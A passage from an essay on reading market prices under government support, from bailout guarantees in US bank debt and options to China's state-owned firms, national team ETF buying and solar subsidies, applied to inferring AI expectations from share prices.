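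An observer who read a large bank's spread as if it were a mid-sized bank's would have seen only a fifth of any increase in risk. Multiplying changes in the large bank's spread by five corrects this on average, but the right multiplier changed within weeks in 2008, when an accurate reading mattered most.

### Measuring the guarantee with options

Kelly, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh (2016), in *Too-Systemic-to-Fail*, measured the expected rescue from prices alone, using put options. A put insures its owner against a fall in a share's price by paying one dollar for every dollar the share ends up below an agreed level. An investor who fears a banking crash can buy a put on each bank or a single put on an index of all of them.

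In an invented example, two banks' shares cost $100 each. The put on each bank pays if its share falls below $80, and the index put pays if their combined price falls below $160. In a crash, a share falls to $20. If both banks crash, the government may rescue the second and restore its share to $100.

| Outcome | Bank A | Bank B | Two single puts pay | Index put pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A crashes | $20 | $100 | $60 | $40 |
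| Both crash, no rescue | $20 | $20 | $120 | $120 |
| Both crash, B rescued | $20 | $100 | $60 | $40 |

Together, the puts on individual banks always pay at least as much as the put on the bank index, so they should cost at least as much. Without a rescue, the extra cost covers only crashes that hit one bank but not the other. A rescue makes a joint crash resemble one of these, because it protects the sector as a whole while one of its banks still fails.

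Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that exactly one bank crashes. If we ignore discounting and any extra charge for risk, the puts cost the following.

| Chance that both banks crash | Investors expect a rescue | Two single puts | Index put | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No | $12 | $10 | $2 |
| 20% | No | $30 | $28 | $2 |
| 5% | Yes | $9 | $6 | $3 |
| 20% | Yes | $18 | $12 | $6 |

As a joint crash becomes more likely, the gap doubles if investors expect a rescue and stays the same if they don't. A gap that widens as banks' fortunes become more closely tied is therefore a sign that investors expect a rescue.

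Kelly and colleagues measured this gap every day from January 2003 to June 2009, using one-year options on the financial companies in the S&P 500. It averaged 1.4 cents per dollar insured before August 2007 and 4.6 cents during the crisis. It reached 12.4 cents on 9 March 2009, when insuring the companies one by one cost 69 percent more than insuring an index of them. In the rest of the market, the average rose only from 2.4 to 3.3 cents.

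They then calculated how large the gap should have been without a rescue. The gap widens when shares become more volatile and narrows when they move together more closely. Volatility and correlation both changed in the crisis, and the average correlation between financial shares rose from 0.49 to 0.67. The Black-Scholes formula, the standard way to price options, predicted that the gap would grow by 1.3 cents, but the gap grew by 3.2 cents. A second model, which allows for sudden jumps in share prices, was no more accurate.

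They then added a limit on the sector's total losses to the second model, to represent a rescue, and found that it could match the option prices. Removing the limit shows what index puts would have cost if nobody had expected a rescue. By this estimate, the guarantee made the puts 73 percent cheaper on average during the crisis and was worth an average of $282 billion to shareholders in the financial sector.

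Fear doesn't explain the gap. Frightened investors pay more for protection against a general crash, which raises the price of the index put most and should have narrowed the gap. Difficulty in trading the options doesn't explain it either, since the gap remained large even at the least favourable quoted prices. No such gap opened when technology shares crashed just as badly between 2000 and 2002, with no rescue in prospect. The gap grew by an average of 31 percent in the five days after announcements that made a rescue more likely, and shrank by 38 percent after announcements that made one less likely.

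This is strong evidence that investors expected a rescue of the sector, but the dollar figure is less certain because it depends on the model, as Kelly and colleagues acknowledge. They also point out that crash insurance can get cheaper as a crash approaches, because a rescue becomes more likely, so its price can be a misleading measure of danger.

Shareholders valued the guarantee even though, as *Still Too Big to Fail?* (Duffie 2020) notes, rescues generally wiped out the banks' shareholders while creditors got all their money back. Investors couldn't know in advance how the government would treat them. A promise to creditors can also help shareholders before a rescue, because the threat of bankruptcy starts to damage a bank while its shares are still worth something.

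### Whether investors still expected rescues after the reforms

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was meant to make creditors bear the losses when a large bank fails. Regulators in many countries also developed a procedure called bail-in, which turns part of a failing bank's debt into shares. If investors expected these reforms to work, spreads on large banks' debt should have risen for any given level of risk.

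*The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) found that large American banks paid roughly 170 percent more for wholesale debt, such as bonds, after the 2008 financial crisis than before it, controlling for the risk of insolvency. The banks had much more capital by then, which should have made borrowing cheaper. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest banks, reports that insuring their debt against default cost about 0.25 percent a year in 2007 and about 1 percent in 2022.

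The argument uses a simple relationship, which Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2019) set out in an earlier presentation:

S = p × L × (1 − π)

S is the spread, p is the yearly probability of insolvency, L is the fraction of their money that lenders would lose without a rescue, and π is the probability of a rescue if the bank becomes insolvent. These probabilities include compensation for risk, so they can differ from the true odds. If the spread becomes 2.7 times as large while p and L stay the same, the probability of no rescue, 1 − π, must have grown by the same factor.

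The change in the chance of a rescue is much easier to estimate than the chance itself. In the 2019 presentation, a 20 percent chance of rescue after the crisis implied a 63 percent chance before it, and a zero chance afterwards implied 49 percent before. In both cases the chance of no rescue roughly doubled. The published version estimates a far higher chance of rescue. According to the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025), investors saw about a 5 percent chance of no rescue before the crisis and 10 to 20 percent afterwards, when they still thought a rescue about 87 percent likely on average.

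That uncertainty matters for judging how risky a bank's business is. The next table shows the yearly loss lenders would expect without a rescue if the spread were 50 basis points.

| Assumed chance of rescue | Expected yearly loss without a rescue |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6% |
| 63% | 1.4% |
| 87% | 3.8% |
| 95% | 10% |

When investors are nearly certain of a rescue, a small error in estimating their confidence greatly changes the loss implied by market prices. Lowering the estimated chance of rescue from 95 to 90 percent halves that loss. The bonds of an AI company that lenders expected the government to save would need the same correction for the chance of rescue.

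Falasconi (2026), in *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads*, reached similar levels by a different method. He estimated the probability of default from options on banks' shares and found that after 2010 it returned to its level before the crisis, while spreads stayed high. Lenders must therefore have expected to lose more in a default. In his model, the chance of rescue was about 94 percent before 2008, fell to 75 percent with the Dodd-Frank Act and later recovered to about 85 percent. The average spread rose by 34 basis points. Lower expectations of rescue added 28 and weaker bank assets added 18, while stricter capital rules subtracted 12.

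Other studies disagree about what the reforms achieved. In 2016 Acharya and colleagues found no significant change in expected support after the Dodd-Frank Act. During the crisis, some banks had issued both bonds with an explicit federal guarantee and similar bonds without one. If investors had stopped expecting rescues, the explicit guarantee should have become more valuable, but its value fell. However, Acharya, Anginer and Warburton (2022) extended the data to 2020 and found that after 2012 large financial companies' spreads were as sensitive to risk as those of smaller ones. The second version deserves more weight because the first had only about two years of data after the Act.

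*What Can Volatility Smiles Tell Us About the Too-Big-to-Fail Problem?* supports the opposite conclusion. It finds from option prices that the risk of extreme losses rose persistently across American banking after the crisis, except at the banks that the Dodd-Frank Act designated as systemically important. Investors may have treated the designation as a list of banks that the government would save. But those banks also faced stricter rules, which could have made them safer whether or not investors expected a rescue.

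Economists have also said before that too big to fail was over. One study found that spreads on bank debt did not reflect risk in 1983 but did by 1991, when Congress passed a law to limit rescues. A later study found that spreads at the 11 banks named as too big to fail in 1984 were still less sensitive to risk than those at other banks well into the 1990s.

Most of the evidence suggests that investors became less confident of a government rescue after 2008, though they probably still think one is likely. Governments have given them some reason to think so. For example, an Australian National University article on Berndt and Zhu's research notes that when Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023, the Swiss government helped UBS, a rival bank, take it over.

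### When strong and weak companies trade at the same price

In the bank studies, the guarantee weakens the effect of risk on the price. A rescue can also make it impossible to tell a strong company from a weak one by price. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott showed this in a 2010 paper, and *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (Bond and Goldstein, 2009) explains it in simpler terms.

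Suppose the government adds 30 to the value of any company worth less than 50, and traders know both the rule and what each company is worth. A company worth 40 will trade at 70, and so will a company worth 70 that gets no help. Any price from 50 up to 80 could belong to a company with or without government help. Bad news can also raise the price. If it lowers a company's value from 51 to 49, the company qualifies for help and its price rises to 79.

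The government in this example must already know what companies are worth to apply its rule. If officials try to learn this from the price, no price for the weaker company will match its value after they respond. If the company worth 40 without help trades at 70, officials can't tell it from a company worth 70 without help. If they help both, the stronger one becomes worth 100, so 70 was too low a price for it. If they help neither, the weaker one is worth only 40, so 70 was too high. But if the weaker company trades at 40, officials will see that it is weak and help it, which makes it worth 70.

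Bond, Goldstein and Prescott interpret this result as a market breakdown. Real markets rarely stop altogether, but the price of such a company would probably swing with rumours about the government's plans.

Officials can avoid the problem if they have fairly good information of their own, even if they don't know the company's exact value. If an inspection shows that a company is worth something near 40 and certainly not 70, they can work out the exact value from a price of 70. If their information is less precise, it is unpredictable whether the price will reveal all or only part of what traders know. Likewise, when a company may receive help, outside observers can use its price only if its accounts or products already show roughly how strong it is.

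### Why rescues discourage research

The example assumed that traders know what companies are worth, but a rescue also gives them less reason to find out. Suppose a company's shares are equally likely to be worth 40 or 70. Without a rescue, uninformed traders will pay about 55, and someone who learns the true value can make 15 a share by buying or selling. If the government adds 30 a share when the value is 40, the shares are worth 70 either way, and a trader earns nothing by researching the company.

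The incentive reverses if the government makes weak companies weaker, for example by closing failing banks. If the government takes 30 from a company worth 40, the share is worth either 10 or 70. Uninformed traders will pay 40, and the same research now earns 30 a share.

Traders who already have information must also decide how heavily to bet on it, and this depends on whether officials act on the share price or on information of their own. In the model that Bond and Goldstein circulated in 2011 and published in 2015, the government helps companies below a certain value and takes money from those above it. Slightly simplified, the amount that traders bet on a given piece of information is proportional to

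(1 − c) / [(1 − c)² × V + c² × N]

V is the traders' remaining uncertainty about what the company is worth, and N is the error in the officials' own information, both measured as variances. c is the strength of the policy multiplied by the weight officials give their own information. If the government helps weak companies, c is positive, and if it penalises them, c is negative.

| Policy | c | Betting, compared with no intervention |
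|---|---|---|
| Help for weak companies, using officials' own information | 0.3 | 37% more |
| Either policy, using only the share price | 0 | The same |
| Penalties for weak companies, using officials' own information | −0.3 | 24% less |

The percentages assume that V is 100 and N is 25. Government help protects traders from their own mistakes when it is based on officials' own information, but not when officials base it on the market price.

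Penalties have the opposite effect. When officials use their own information to punish weak companies, a trader who has overestimated a company loses money from both its weakness and the penalty. If officials rely more on the share price, traders no longer face that extra risk, so they bet more and the price becomes more informative.

A government that plans moderate rescues would therefore do better to commit in advance to giving prices less weight than it will later want to. Inspecting companies also helps, both because officials learn from the inspections and because prices become more informative as officials rely on them less. Bond and Goldstein show that adding a second traded security can sometimes reduce the total information in prices, so watching more markets may not help.

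### Shareholders who trade to bring about a rescue

These models assume that no single trader is large enough to influence the government. *Trading for Bailouts* (Ahnert, Machado and Pereira, 2023) studies a trader who is. Officials in the model want to rescue only companies that can recover, and they watch share trading to identify them. A large shareholder who learns that a company cannot recover would normally sell, but selling would reveal the bad news and might prevent a rescue, so it can be better to hold the shares or even buy more.

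Even a small stake can cause this if everyone is already pessimistic. The share price is then so low that selling would earn little, so the shareholder gives up almost nothing by hiding the truth. But officials who know that large shareholders have this motive may ignore the trading altogether and refuse a rescue they would otherwise have approved.

In November 2008 the Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal raised his stake in Citigroup from about 4 percent to 5 percent and said the shares were dramatically undervalued. Four days later the government rescued the bank. Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway also bought into several financial companies that autumn, before they received public money, and Buffett said he expected the government to "do the right thing". Both men may have believed what they said, but an outsider could not tell from their purchases whether they were betting on the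 businesses or on government rescues.

Ahnert and colleagues suggest giving some help early, before officials consult the market. Large shareholders then have less to gain from further help and less reason to disguise what they know. The early money may go to a company that doesn't deserve it, but the expected total cost can still be lower because officials learn more before deciding on further help.

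## China's state-owned companies and official share buying

The US government supports private companies mostly in emergencies, and investors have to guess whether it will step in. In China, state support is routine. Central and provincial governments own many of the largest borrowers, and state funds buy shares when the market falls sharply. Chinese prices still contain a good deal of information about individual companies, but they are a poorer guide to what investors expect of a whole industry, which is what someone forecasting AI wants to know.

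### What state ownership is worth to a borrower

Lenders to China's state-owned companies expect the government to help if a company runs out of money, so they accept lower yields. Geng and Pan (2023), in *The SOE Premium and Government Support in China's Credit Market*, compared the bonds of listed state-owned and private companies, controlling for credit rating, maturity and other features. State-owned companies paid about 20 basis points less than private ones from 2010 to 2013, 27 less from 2014 to early 2018, and 113 less from the second quarter of 2018 to mid-2020.

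In April 2018, Chinese regulators restricted shadow banking, meaning lending outside the ordinary banking system. Shadow banks had been large buyers of corporate bonds, so companies struggled to replace bonds coming due. Refinancing at a loss can push even a sound company into default, but government support can prevent this. In Geng and Pan's model, the chance of government support never changes, but support becomes much more valuable when credit is scarce. The model fits the wider gap well, partly because Geng and Pan assumed that liquidity shocks became twice as frequent in that quarter.

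A correction for state support can therefore go out of date within months. Someone who measured the advantage at 27 basis points in early 2018 and kept using that figure would have attributed the other 86 points to differences between the companies' businesses.

State ownership also affected how spreads responded to risk. The table shows how much a spread rose when default risk rose by one standard deviation.

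| Measure of default risk | Period | State-owned companies | Private companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own finances | 2014 to early 2018 | 23 basis points | 24 basis points |
| The company's own finances | Mid-2018 to mid-2020 | 20 basis points | 79 basis points |
| Finances, market liquidity and government support | Mid-2018 to mid-2020 | 51 basis points | 105 basis points |

After the credit squeeze, state-owned companies' spreads responded to the condition of the business only a quarter as much as private companies' spreads did, much like the spreads of large American banks before 2012. The state-owned companies' spreads responded more strongly to the broader measure, which takes account of the government's stake, so lenders seem to have cared more about who owned the company than about how the business was doing.

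The difference in borrowing costs also affected profits. Before 2018, private companies' quarterly profits, as a share of assets, were 0.55 percentage points higher than those of state-owned companies. That lead disappeared after the squeeze, and profits fell more at private companies whose default risk had risen more. State support for one AI company could likewise weaken its rivals, and an observer might then mistake the favoured company's lower yield for a sign of better technology.

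### The default of Yongcheng Coal

On 10 November 2020, Yongcheng Coal and Electricity, a state-owned miner in Henan province, failed to repay a bond of 1 billion yuan, or about $150 million. A Chinese rating agency had given the company its highest rating a month earlier, according to Caixin's *State-Owned Coal Miner’s $150 Million Default Threatens Debt-Ridden Parent* (2020). State-owned companies in Henan cancelled four bond sales worth 3.1 billion yuan that month, according to Caixin's *State Firms Jettison Bond Issuance Plans After Peer’s Shocking Default* (2020).

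*The Implicit Government Guarantee as a Spillover Channel* (Li and Zhang, 2024) explains why such a small default alarmed the whole market. A government rescues a company only if it is both willing and able to. When no rescue comes, investors can't tell whether the government was unwilling or unable, so they become less confident about rescues everywhere.

For example, suppose investors see an 80 percent chance that officials still want to rescue local companies. If officials do, a province with healthy finances succeeds in rescuing a company 95 percent of the time, and a province with weak finances 70 percent. If they don't, no rescue happens. A default in the weak province lowers the chance that officials still want rescues from 80 to 55 percent, while a default in the healthy province lowers it to 17 percent. The research group MacroPolo (2020) described Henan's finances as relatively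 sound, which helps explain the shock.

Li and Zhang compared bonds issued by local state-owned companies across provinces between 26 October and 27 November. Spreads rose 50 basis points more in provinces with weak finances than in those with strong finances, about 30 percent of the average spread. The extra rise came from low-rated bonds, as expected, since a guarantee matters little when lenders see almost no risk of default. The gap kept widening for several months, so it was probably more than a brief panic. Distrust of company accounts doesn't seem to explain it, because the gap didn't widen again in July 2021, when Yongcheng turned out to have committed fraud.

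The exact figure is uncertain because more than 95 percent of the daily observations involve no trade, and other state-owned companies also defaulted that month. But the direction of the effect is convincing, and the episode gives a rare view of how much a guarantee was worth, since most of the other companies' businesses had hardly changed in five weeks. An observer who didn't know about the default could easily have mistaken the wider spreads for bad news about those businesses.

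The guarantee did not disappear. According to the consultancy AKE (2020), Yongcheng's creditors agreed to wait nine months for their money, reportedly with the Henan government's help. A single default can therefore change the price of an implicit guarantee without showing whether the guarantee exists.

### Official purchases of shares

Chinese share prices rose by more than 150 percent in the year to June 2015, partly because new investors bought with borrowed money. Prices then fell by more than 30 percent, lenders demanded repayment, and those investors had to sell, which threatened to push prices down further. The government organised a group of investment firms, known as the national team, to buy shares. Since 2023 the main official buyer has been Central Huijin, a state investment company, which buys exchange-traded funds (ETFs).

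| Period | What state investors bought | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| June to September 2015 | Shares in 1,365 companies, about half of those listed | 6% of the market's value |
| One day in October 2023 | ETFs | About 10 billion yuan |
| April to June 2025 | ETFs | More than $26.4 billion |
| October 2026 | 21 ETFs with large state holdings | 251 billion yuan |
| 2 to 27 November 2026 | The same 21 ETFs | 420 billion yuan |

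The 2015 figures are from Brunnermeier and colleagues. The 2023 figure is a brokers' estimate reported by The Edge Singapore, and the 2025 figure is from Yicai Global's *Chinese Sovereign Fund Pours Over USD26.4 Billion Into Mainland ETFs*. The 2026 figures are from *稳市的国家队都买了啥？*, by the Chinese news service 财联社 (2026). They cover all money flowing into the funds, including private investors' money, but the pattern of inflows suggests most of it was official. On the nine days in November when the Shanghai index fell, 12 funds in which Huijin is a major holder received 80 percent of the inflow.

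Official investors seem to sell as well as buy. *稳市的国家队，都买了什么？* (新浪财经, 2026) reports that the 21 funds had a net outflow of 794 billion yuan for 2026 even after two months of heavy inflows, so state investors had probably sold a great deal earlier in the year.

Between 16 and 26 November, about 260 billion yuan flowed into the 21 funds without stopping the market's fall. On 27 November the State Council, China's cabinet, promised a larger stabilising role for Huijin and ample liquidity. Its press release was the first from the council to use the term "national team", according to Yicai Global's *China to Give Greater Role to State-Backed Funds to Steady Capital Market* (2026). On this news, the market recovered most of two weeks' losses in one afternoon. The Shanghai index rose 3.7 percent that day, and the STAR 50, an index of large companies on Shanghai's technology board, rose 15.1 percent,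 according to 中华网's *稳市的国家队都买了啥 重点增持ETF稳固市场* (2026).

### Why a government trades against the market

The model by Brunnermeier and colleagues explains both why a government might buy and sell shares in this way and how it can make prices less informative. It begins with a market without a government. Inexperienced traders, known as noise traders, buy and sell random amounts for reasons unrelated to a company's value. Other investors take the opposite side, but they plan to sell after one period, so they need compensation for the risk that the price will move against them. In the simplest version, where everyone knows the company's value, this gives

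p × R = γ × (A + p² × S)

Here p is how far one unit of noise trading moves the price, R is one plus the interest rate, and γ measures investors' risk aversion. A is the risk from the company itself, and S is the variance of noise trading. The left side is the average profit from trading against one unit of noise, and the right side is the profit investors require.

Since p is on both sides of the equation, noise makes the price riskier, so investors demand more compensation, which makes the price even more sensitive to noise. With the paper's illustrative values, p is 1.05 when S is 0.10 and 1.59 when S is 0.26. Above about 0.27 the equation has no solution, meaning that no discount would persuade investors to buy what noise traders want to sell. A government can prevent this breakdown because it can wait for prices to recover. Enough private investors with long horizons could also prevent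 it, making government intervention unnecessary.

The government tries to offset a fraction θ of the noise trading, but lobbying, bias and poor information introduce errors into its own trades. The more it trades, the larger these errors become. The noise that remains is

remaining noise = S × [(1 − θ)² + θ² × e]

where e measures how error-prone the government is. The paper's main example sets e to 2.

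| Fraction of noise the government tries to offset | Noise that remains |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| One fifth | 72% |
| One third | 67% |
| Two thirds | 100% |
| All | 200% |

Moderate intervention calms the market, but a government that tried to remove all the noise would double it.

### How investors come to study the government

The full model drops the assumption that everyone knows the company's value. Each investor researches either the company or the error in the government's next trade, whichever removes more uncertainty about the investor's eventual selling price. The choice depends on how heavily the government trades and on what the next group of investors will study.

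In the paper's example, all investors research the company when θ is below 0.22. Between 0.22 and 0.40, they may settle on researching either the company or the government. Above 0.40, they all research the government, and the price reflects no private research about the company.

Prices also become less volatile when investors stop researching companies. Investors who have researched a company often disagree with the government about its value, so the government trades against them as well as against the noise traders. Without that research, they rely on the same public information as the government and trade alongside it. An outsider could easily mistake the stability for confidence, even though the price has moved further from the company's value.

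A government that cares mainly about calm markets will accept this loss. In the example, it intervenes heavily enough to make investors study the government instead of companies once the variance of noise trading exceeds 0.05. A government that wanted accurate prices would not intervene that heavily until the variance reached 0.33. Promising restraint may not help, because once investors have done their research, the government is tempted to intervene more than it promised. Investors who foresee this will study the government from the start.

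The thresholds come from invented values, so they can't show how close China is to this outcome, but what happened in 2015 fits the mechanism. Dang, Li and Wang (2023), in *Government Stock Purchase Undermines Price Informativeness*, found that the national team's purchases reduced both volatility and price informativeness. The effects came from the disclosure of which shares the state held, after which investors produced less information about companies. The market's response to the cabinet's statement in November 2026 also fits, but investors would have welcomed a promise of more buying even if they had researched every company thoroughly.

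### Evidence that Chinese share prices predict profits

Carpenter, Lu and Whitelaw (2021), in *The real value of China’s stock market*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. For each year they estimated

future profit = a + b × ln(market value) + c × current profit

with profits and market value measured relative to the company's assets, and with controls for industry. Their measure of price informativeness is b multiplied by the standard deviation of ln(market value). It shows how much more a company with a high valuation went on to earn than one with an average valuation. The table gives the result for profits three years later, as a percentage of assets.

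| Year of the share price | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 2.1% | 6.0% |
| 2002 | 0.6% | 6.2% |
| 2004 | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| 2008 | 5.9% | 4.6% |
| 2011 | 3.1% | 4.1% |

Chinese share prices predicted profits poorly around 2000, when fraud and manipulation were common. From 2004, they predicted profits about as well as American share prices did. Carpenter and colleagues link the improvement to tighter regulation and to a 2005 reform that allowed investors to trade many more shares.

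State-owned companies were an exception. Until 2008 their share prices were about as informative as those of private companies, but from 2009 they were less informative. The government had responded to the financial crisis with a 4 trillion yuan stimulus, and state banks lent much of it to state-owned companies. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that this unpredictable support made profits harder to forecast.

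Some of the apparent accuracy of share prices as forecasts may also be false. *When Stock Prices Become Targets* (He, Jiang and Xiong, 2026) used data up to 2024 and found that highly valued Chinese companies did report higher profits, but mainly in the short run. Much of the increase came from one-off gains, such as asset sales and subsidies, rather than cash from operations. He, Jiang and Xiong argue that a high share price puts pressure on managers to report the profits investors expect. After a 2020 reform made one-off gains less useful for avoiding removal from the stock exchange, companies that had relied on them reported fewer, and share prices predicted profits less well. If officials subsidise companies that investors already favour, the subsidies can make share prices look like good forecasts.

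These findings conflict less than they seem to. Carpenter and colleagues' profit data end in 2016, so the latest share prices they could compare with profits three years later are from 2013. That was two years before the national team's purchases, so their favourable result doesn't cover the episode in which Dang and colleagues found a loss of information. Their result is also strongest for private companies, which received less of the support that made state-owned companies' profits unpredictable.

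The type of intervention also matters. Carpenter and colleagues measure whether investors can tell strong companies from weak ones in the same year. If official buying raised every share price by the same 20 percent, their measure would not change. Purchases of broad ETFs have a fairly similar effect. They can leave prices useful for comparing two chip makers but make the overall price level of chip makers a poor guide to what investors expect from AI.

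### China's AI companies

The Chinese state supports AI companies both through the share market and directly. The third phase of its national chip fund, set up in 2024, has capital of 344 billion yuan. Investments from the fund can keep a chip maker in business through years of losses, and the chip maker's share price will reflect expected state support as well as the quality of its chips. American export controls also give Chinese chip makers customers who might otherwise buy from Nvidia, so an investor may expect these companies to sell well while also expecting Chinese AI to fall behind.

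Prices of new listings are especially hard to interpret. Moore Threads, which designs AI chips, closed its first day of trading in Shanghai in December 2025 at more than five times its offering price. Forecasts for AI can't have changed that much in a day. Regulators tightly control which companies may list and have often suspended new listings, so buyers may pay extra for the few AI shares available.

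Official support probably also affected the technology indices in late 2026. 昝 (2026), in *股票型ETF净申购近8000亿元！“国家队”加力发挥稳市作用*, reported that ETFs tracking the STAR 50 and those tracking the ChiNext, another technology-heavy index, had each taken in more than 100 billion yuan since early October, and that more money came in as prices fell. The STAR 50 traded at 53 times profits (excluding loss-making companies), the ChiNext at 25 times and America's Nasdaq at 28 times.

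If investors expect the STAR 50 and the Nasdaq to trade at the same multiple of profits in ten years, and require the same return from both, the profits of the STAR 50 companies would have to grow about 6.6 percent a year faster than those of the Nasdaq companies. A 15 percent rise in the STAR 50, like the one on 27 November, would increase that figure to 8.1 percent. At a discount rate of 15 percent, the index would also rise by that much if investors expected all of the companies' future profits a year earlier. But the news that day was about the government's plans for the share market, so an observer who read the rise as a shorter AI timeline would almost certainly be wrong.

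Hong Kong prices offer a partial check because Huijin buys mainland funds. For companies listed in both places, He and colleagues found that the Hong Kong price predicted profits better than the mainland price did. If an AI company's shares rose in Shanghai but not in Hong Kong after official purchases, the difference would be a rough measure of the government's effect. MiniMax, which develops AI models, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its shares roughly doubled on the first day without direct support from Huijin's mainland purchases. But Chinese policy also affects Hong Kong prices, which rebounded sharply too after the cabinet's statement, according to Yicai Global.

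Outsiders can learn most from how the share prices of similar Chinese AI companies differ on days without policy news, and from whether the companies earn enough from customers to generate cash without subsidies. This evidence can show which companies investors think are ahead. It reveals much less about when investors expect transformative AI, because a high price for the whole group could equally reflect confidence in the technology, in a protected home market or in continued state buying.

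## Share prices in solar panels and lithium, two industries that states backed

State support raised the prices of many Chinese bonds and shares but eventually lowered them in the solar industry. Subsidies and cheap loans paid for so many factories that panels often sold for less than they cost to make. The makers' shares were therefore a poor guide to how fast solar power would spread. Lithium shares were more informative in the 1950s, when the US government needed lithium for hydrogen bombs and a few small companies produced it.

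### How Chinese support made panels cheap

Chinese city governments were the first to support solar companies, offering them subsidies, tax breaks, cheap land and cash investments from 2007, according to *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025). The central government followed in 2009 with a subsidy for solar power sold to the grid, and named solar a strategic industry in 2010. But IGCC's *How solar developed from the bottom up in China* explains that the companies exported most of their panels until 2012.

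State-owned banks in China lent solar panel manufacturers $18 billion. The manufacturers' output grew tenfold between 2008 and 2012, much faster than demand, according to Physics Today's *Chinese solar industry continues to suffer* (2013). *China's Solar PV Manufacturing and Subsidies* reports that China made 67 percent of the world's panels by 2013.

Between 2004 and 2019, the average world price of solar panels fell by 91 percent and installed capacity grew 173-fold. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues note in a 2026 presentation that costs fell faster than forecasters had expected.

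To find out how much of this the subsidies caused, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues compared cities that adopted them with cities that never did but whose solar industries had been developing similarly. Subsidies raised the number of solar patents by an average of 64 percent. The researchers also used a model of the whole Chinese economy to estimate that local subsidies caused half of the fall in prices and 38 percent of the growth in revenue. These national estimates depend on assumptions about how knowledge spreads between cities, but the comparison between cities is good evidence that the subsidies mattered.

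### What shareholders earned

Suntech was a leading solar panel maker. Ball's *China’s Solar-Panel Boom and Bust* recounts that an investment group in its home city of Wuxi backed it early and that it listed in New York in 2005. Its shares closed at a record $88.35 on 26 December 2007, according to InvestSMART's *Spectacular rise and fall of the Sun King*. pv magazine's *The rise and fall of the Suntech empire* (2013) reported that Suntech defaulted on $541 million of bonds in March 2013. By then its shares had fallen to 59 cents, according to Seed Daily's *China solar giant Suntech falls back to Earth*.

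Suppose an observer in late 2007 had given solar power a 50 percent chance of becoming a major source of energy, and then adjusted that estimate in proportion to Suntech's share price. By March 2013 the estimate would have fallen to 0.3 percent.

But Suntech had problems of its own. €560 million of German government bonds backing some of its projects turned out to be forgeries, according to RenewEconomy's *The rise, fall and unclear future of Suntech*. The Invesco Solar ETF holds many solar companies, so one company's mistakes affect it less. According to MyPlanIQ's *TAN* (2026), the fund lost an average of 6.1 percent a year from April 2008 to June 2026, which would have turned $100 into about $32. By 9 October its price had fallen another 28 percent, according to MarketBeat's *Invesco Solar ETF (TAN) Chart & Stock Price History* (2026).

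Measuring from 2008, soon after Suntech's peak, makes the result look worse, but the fund also did badly from a later start. *Invesco Solar ETF (TAN)* (2024) gives its return over the ten years to June 2024 as 1.76 percent a year, compared with 10.07 percent for an index of world shares. Over that decade, $100 would have grown to $119 in the solar fund and $261 in the index.

The fund's rise was also misleading. It gained 234 percent in 2020, then lost 68 percent over the next four years. It fell 27 percent in 2023, the year China installed 217 gigawatts of solar capacity, about as much as the rest of the world combined.

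Solar manufacturers were still losing money in 2026. In the first nine months, 19 of China's 22 main listed producers made a loss (魏, 2026, *资金博弈光伏周期底部，三季度主产业链亏损逾300亿*). The six largest lost nearly 25 billion yuan, or about $3.7 billion (陆, 2026, *光伏六巨头前三季度亏损250亿元*). One of them, LONGi, shipped 48.6 gigawatts of panels in those nine months, more than 25 times what Suntech shipped in all of 2012. It still recorded its twelfth quarterly loss in a row.

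Weak demand explains some of the 2026 losses. China installed 54 percent less solar capacity in those nine months than in the same period of 2025. But LONGi's losses began in late 2023, long before installations dropped.

### Why subsidies can hurt the companies that receive them

In an invented example, a panel costs $100 to make, with $70 going to materials and labour and $30 to the factory, and sells for $120. The government then starts paying $20 towards the materials and labour for each panel.

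| Situation | Price of a panel | Maker's cost after subsidy | Maker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | $120 | $100 | $20 |
| Subsidy, but nobody can build new factories | $120 | $80 | $40 |
| Subsidy, and companies build until profits disappear | $80 | $80 | $0 |
| Companies have built more factories than buyers need | $50 | $80 | −$30 |

In the last case the factories already exist, so their owners keep them running as long as the price covers the remaining $50 of materials and labour. Buyers save $70 a panel. The government pays $20 of that, and the makers lose their $20 profit and the $30 they spent on the factory.

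Local officials in Chinese cities made such overbuilding more likely, because they advanced their careers by expanding industry and competed to attract solar companies. Their support also affected companies elsewhere. The American think tank ITIF argues in *The Impact of China’s Production Surge on Innovation* (2020) that cheap Chinese panels undermined promising alternative technologies. Even a company with a better design could therefore have lost most of its value.

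The usual correction for a subsidy is to subtract the value of the government's payments from the company's share price. For solar companies, this would make the forecast worse, because the price was already too low to reflect the spread of the technology. The correction would have to add back the profits that competition had eliminated, and nobody can infer those from the share price.

Chinese solar shares now also depend on how far the government will go in closing factories. New energy standards, due to take effect in January 2027, should force out older plants. An index of solar shares rose 7 percent on 5 November 2026, and 魏 thinks further gains depend partly on whether the campaign against excessive competition works. If it does, higher panel prices would benefit shareholders but slow the spread of solar power.

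### How Alchian identified lithium

Armen Alchian, an economist at RAND, worked out from share prices that the hydrogen bomb contained lithium. He used a government yearbook to find which companies produced the likely metals, then followed their shares. Those of the Lithium Corporation of America rose far more than the others. RAND suppressed his memo, which has not survived.

Newhard (2014) reconstructed the study in *The stock market speaks*, using prices printed in newspapers. He chose four companies. Each was either small or specialised enough for a single metal to matter to it, or the only listed producer of a metal. The key date was 1 March 1954, when the United States tested Castle Bravo, its first hydrogen bomb to use a solid lithium fuel.

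| Company (metal) | 31 December 1953 to 26 February 1954 | 26 February to 30 December 1954 | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium Corporation (lithium) | +73% | +224% | +461% |
| Beryllium Corporation (beryllium) | +10% | +49% | +64% |
| American Smelting and Refining (thallium) | +2% | +57% | +61% |
| Metal Hydrides (thorium) | −12% | +84% | +62% |
| Dow Jones index | +5% | +36% | +43% |

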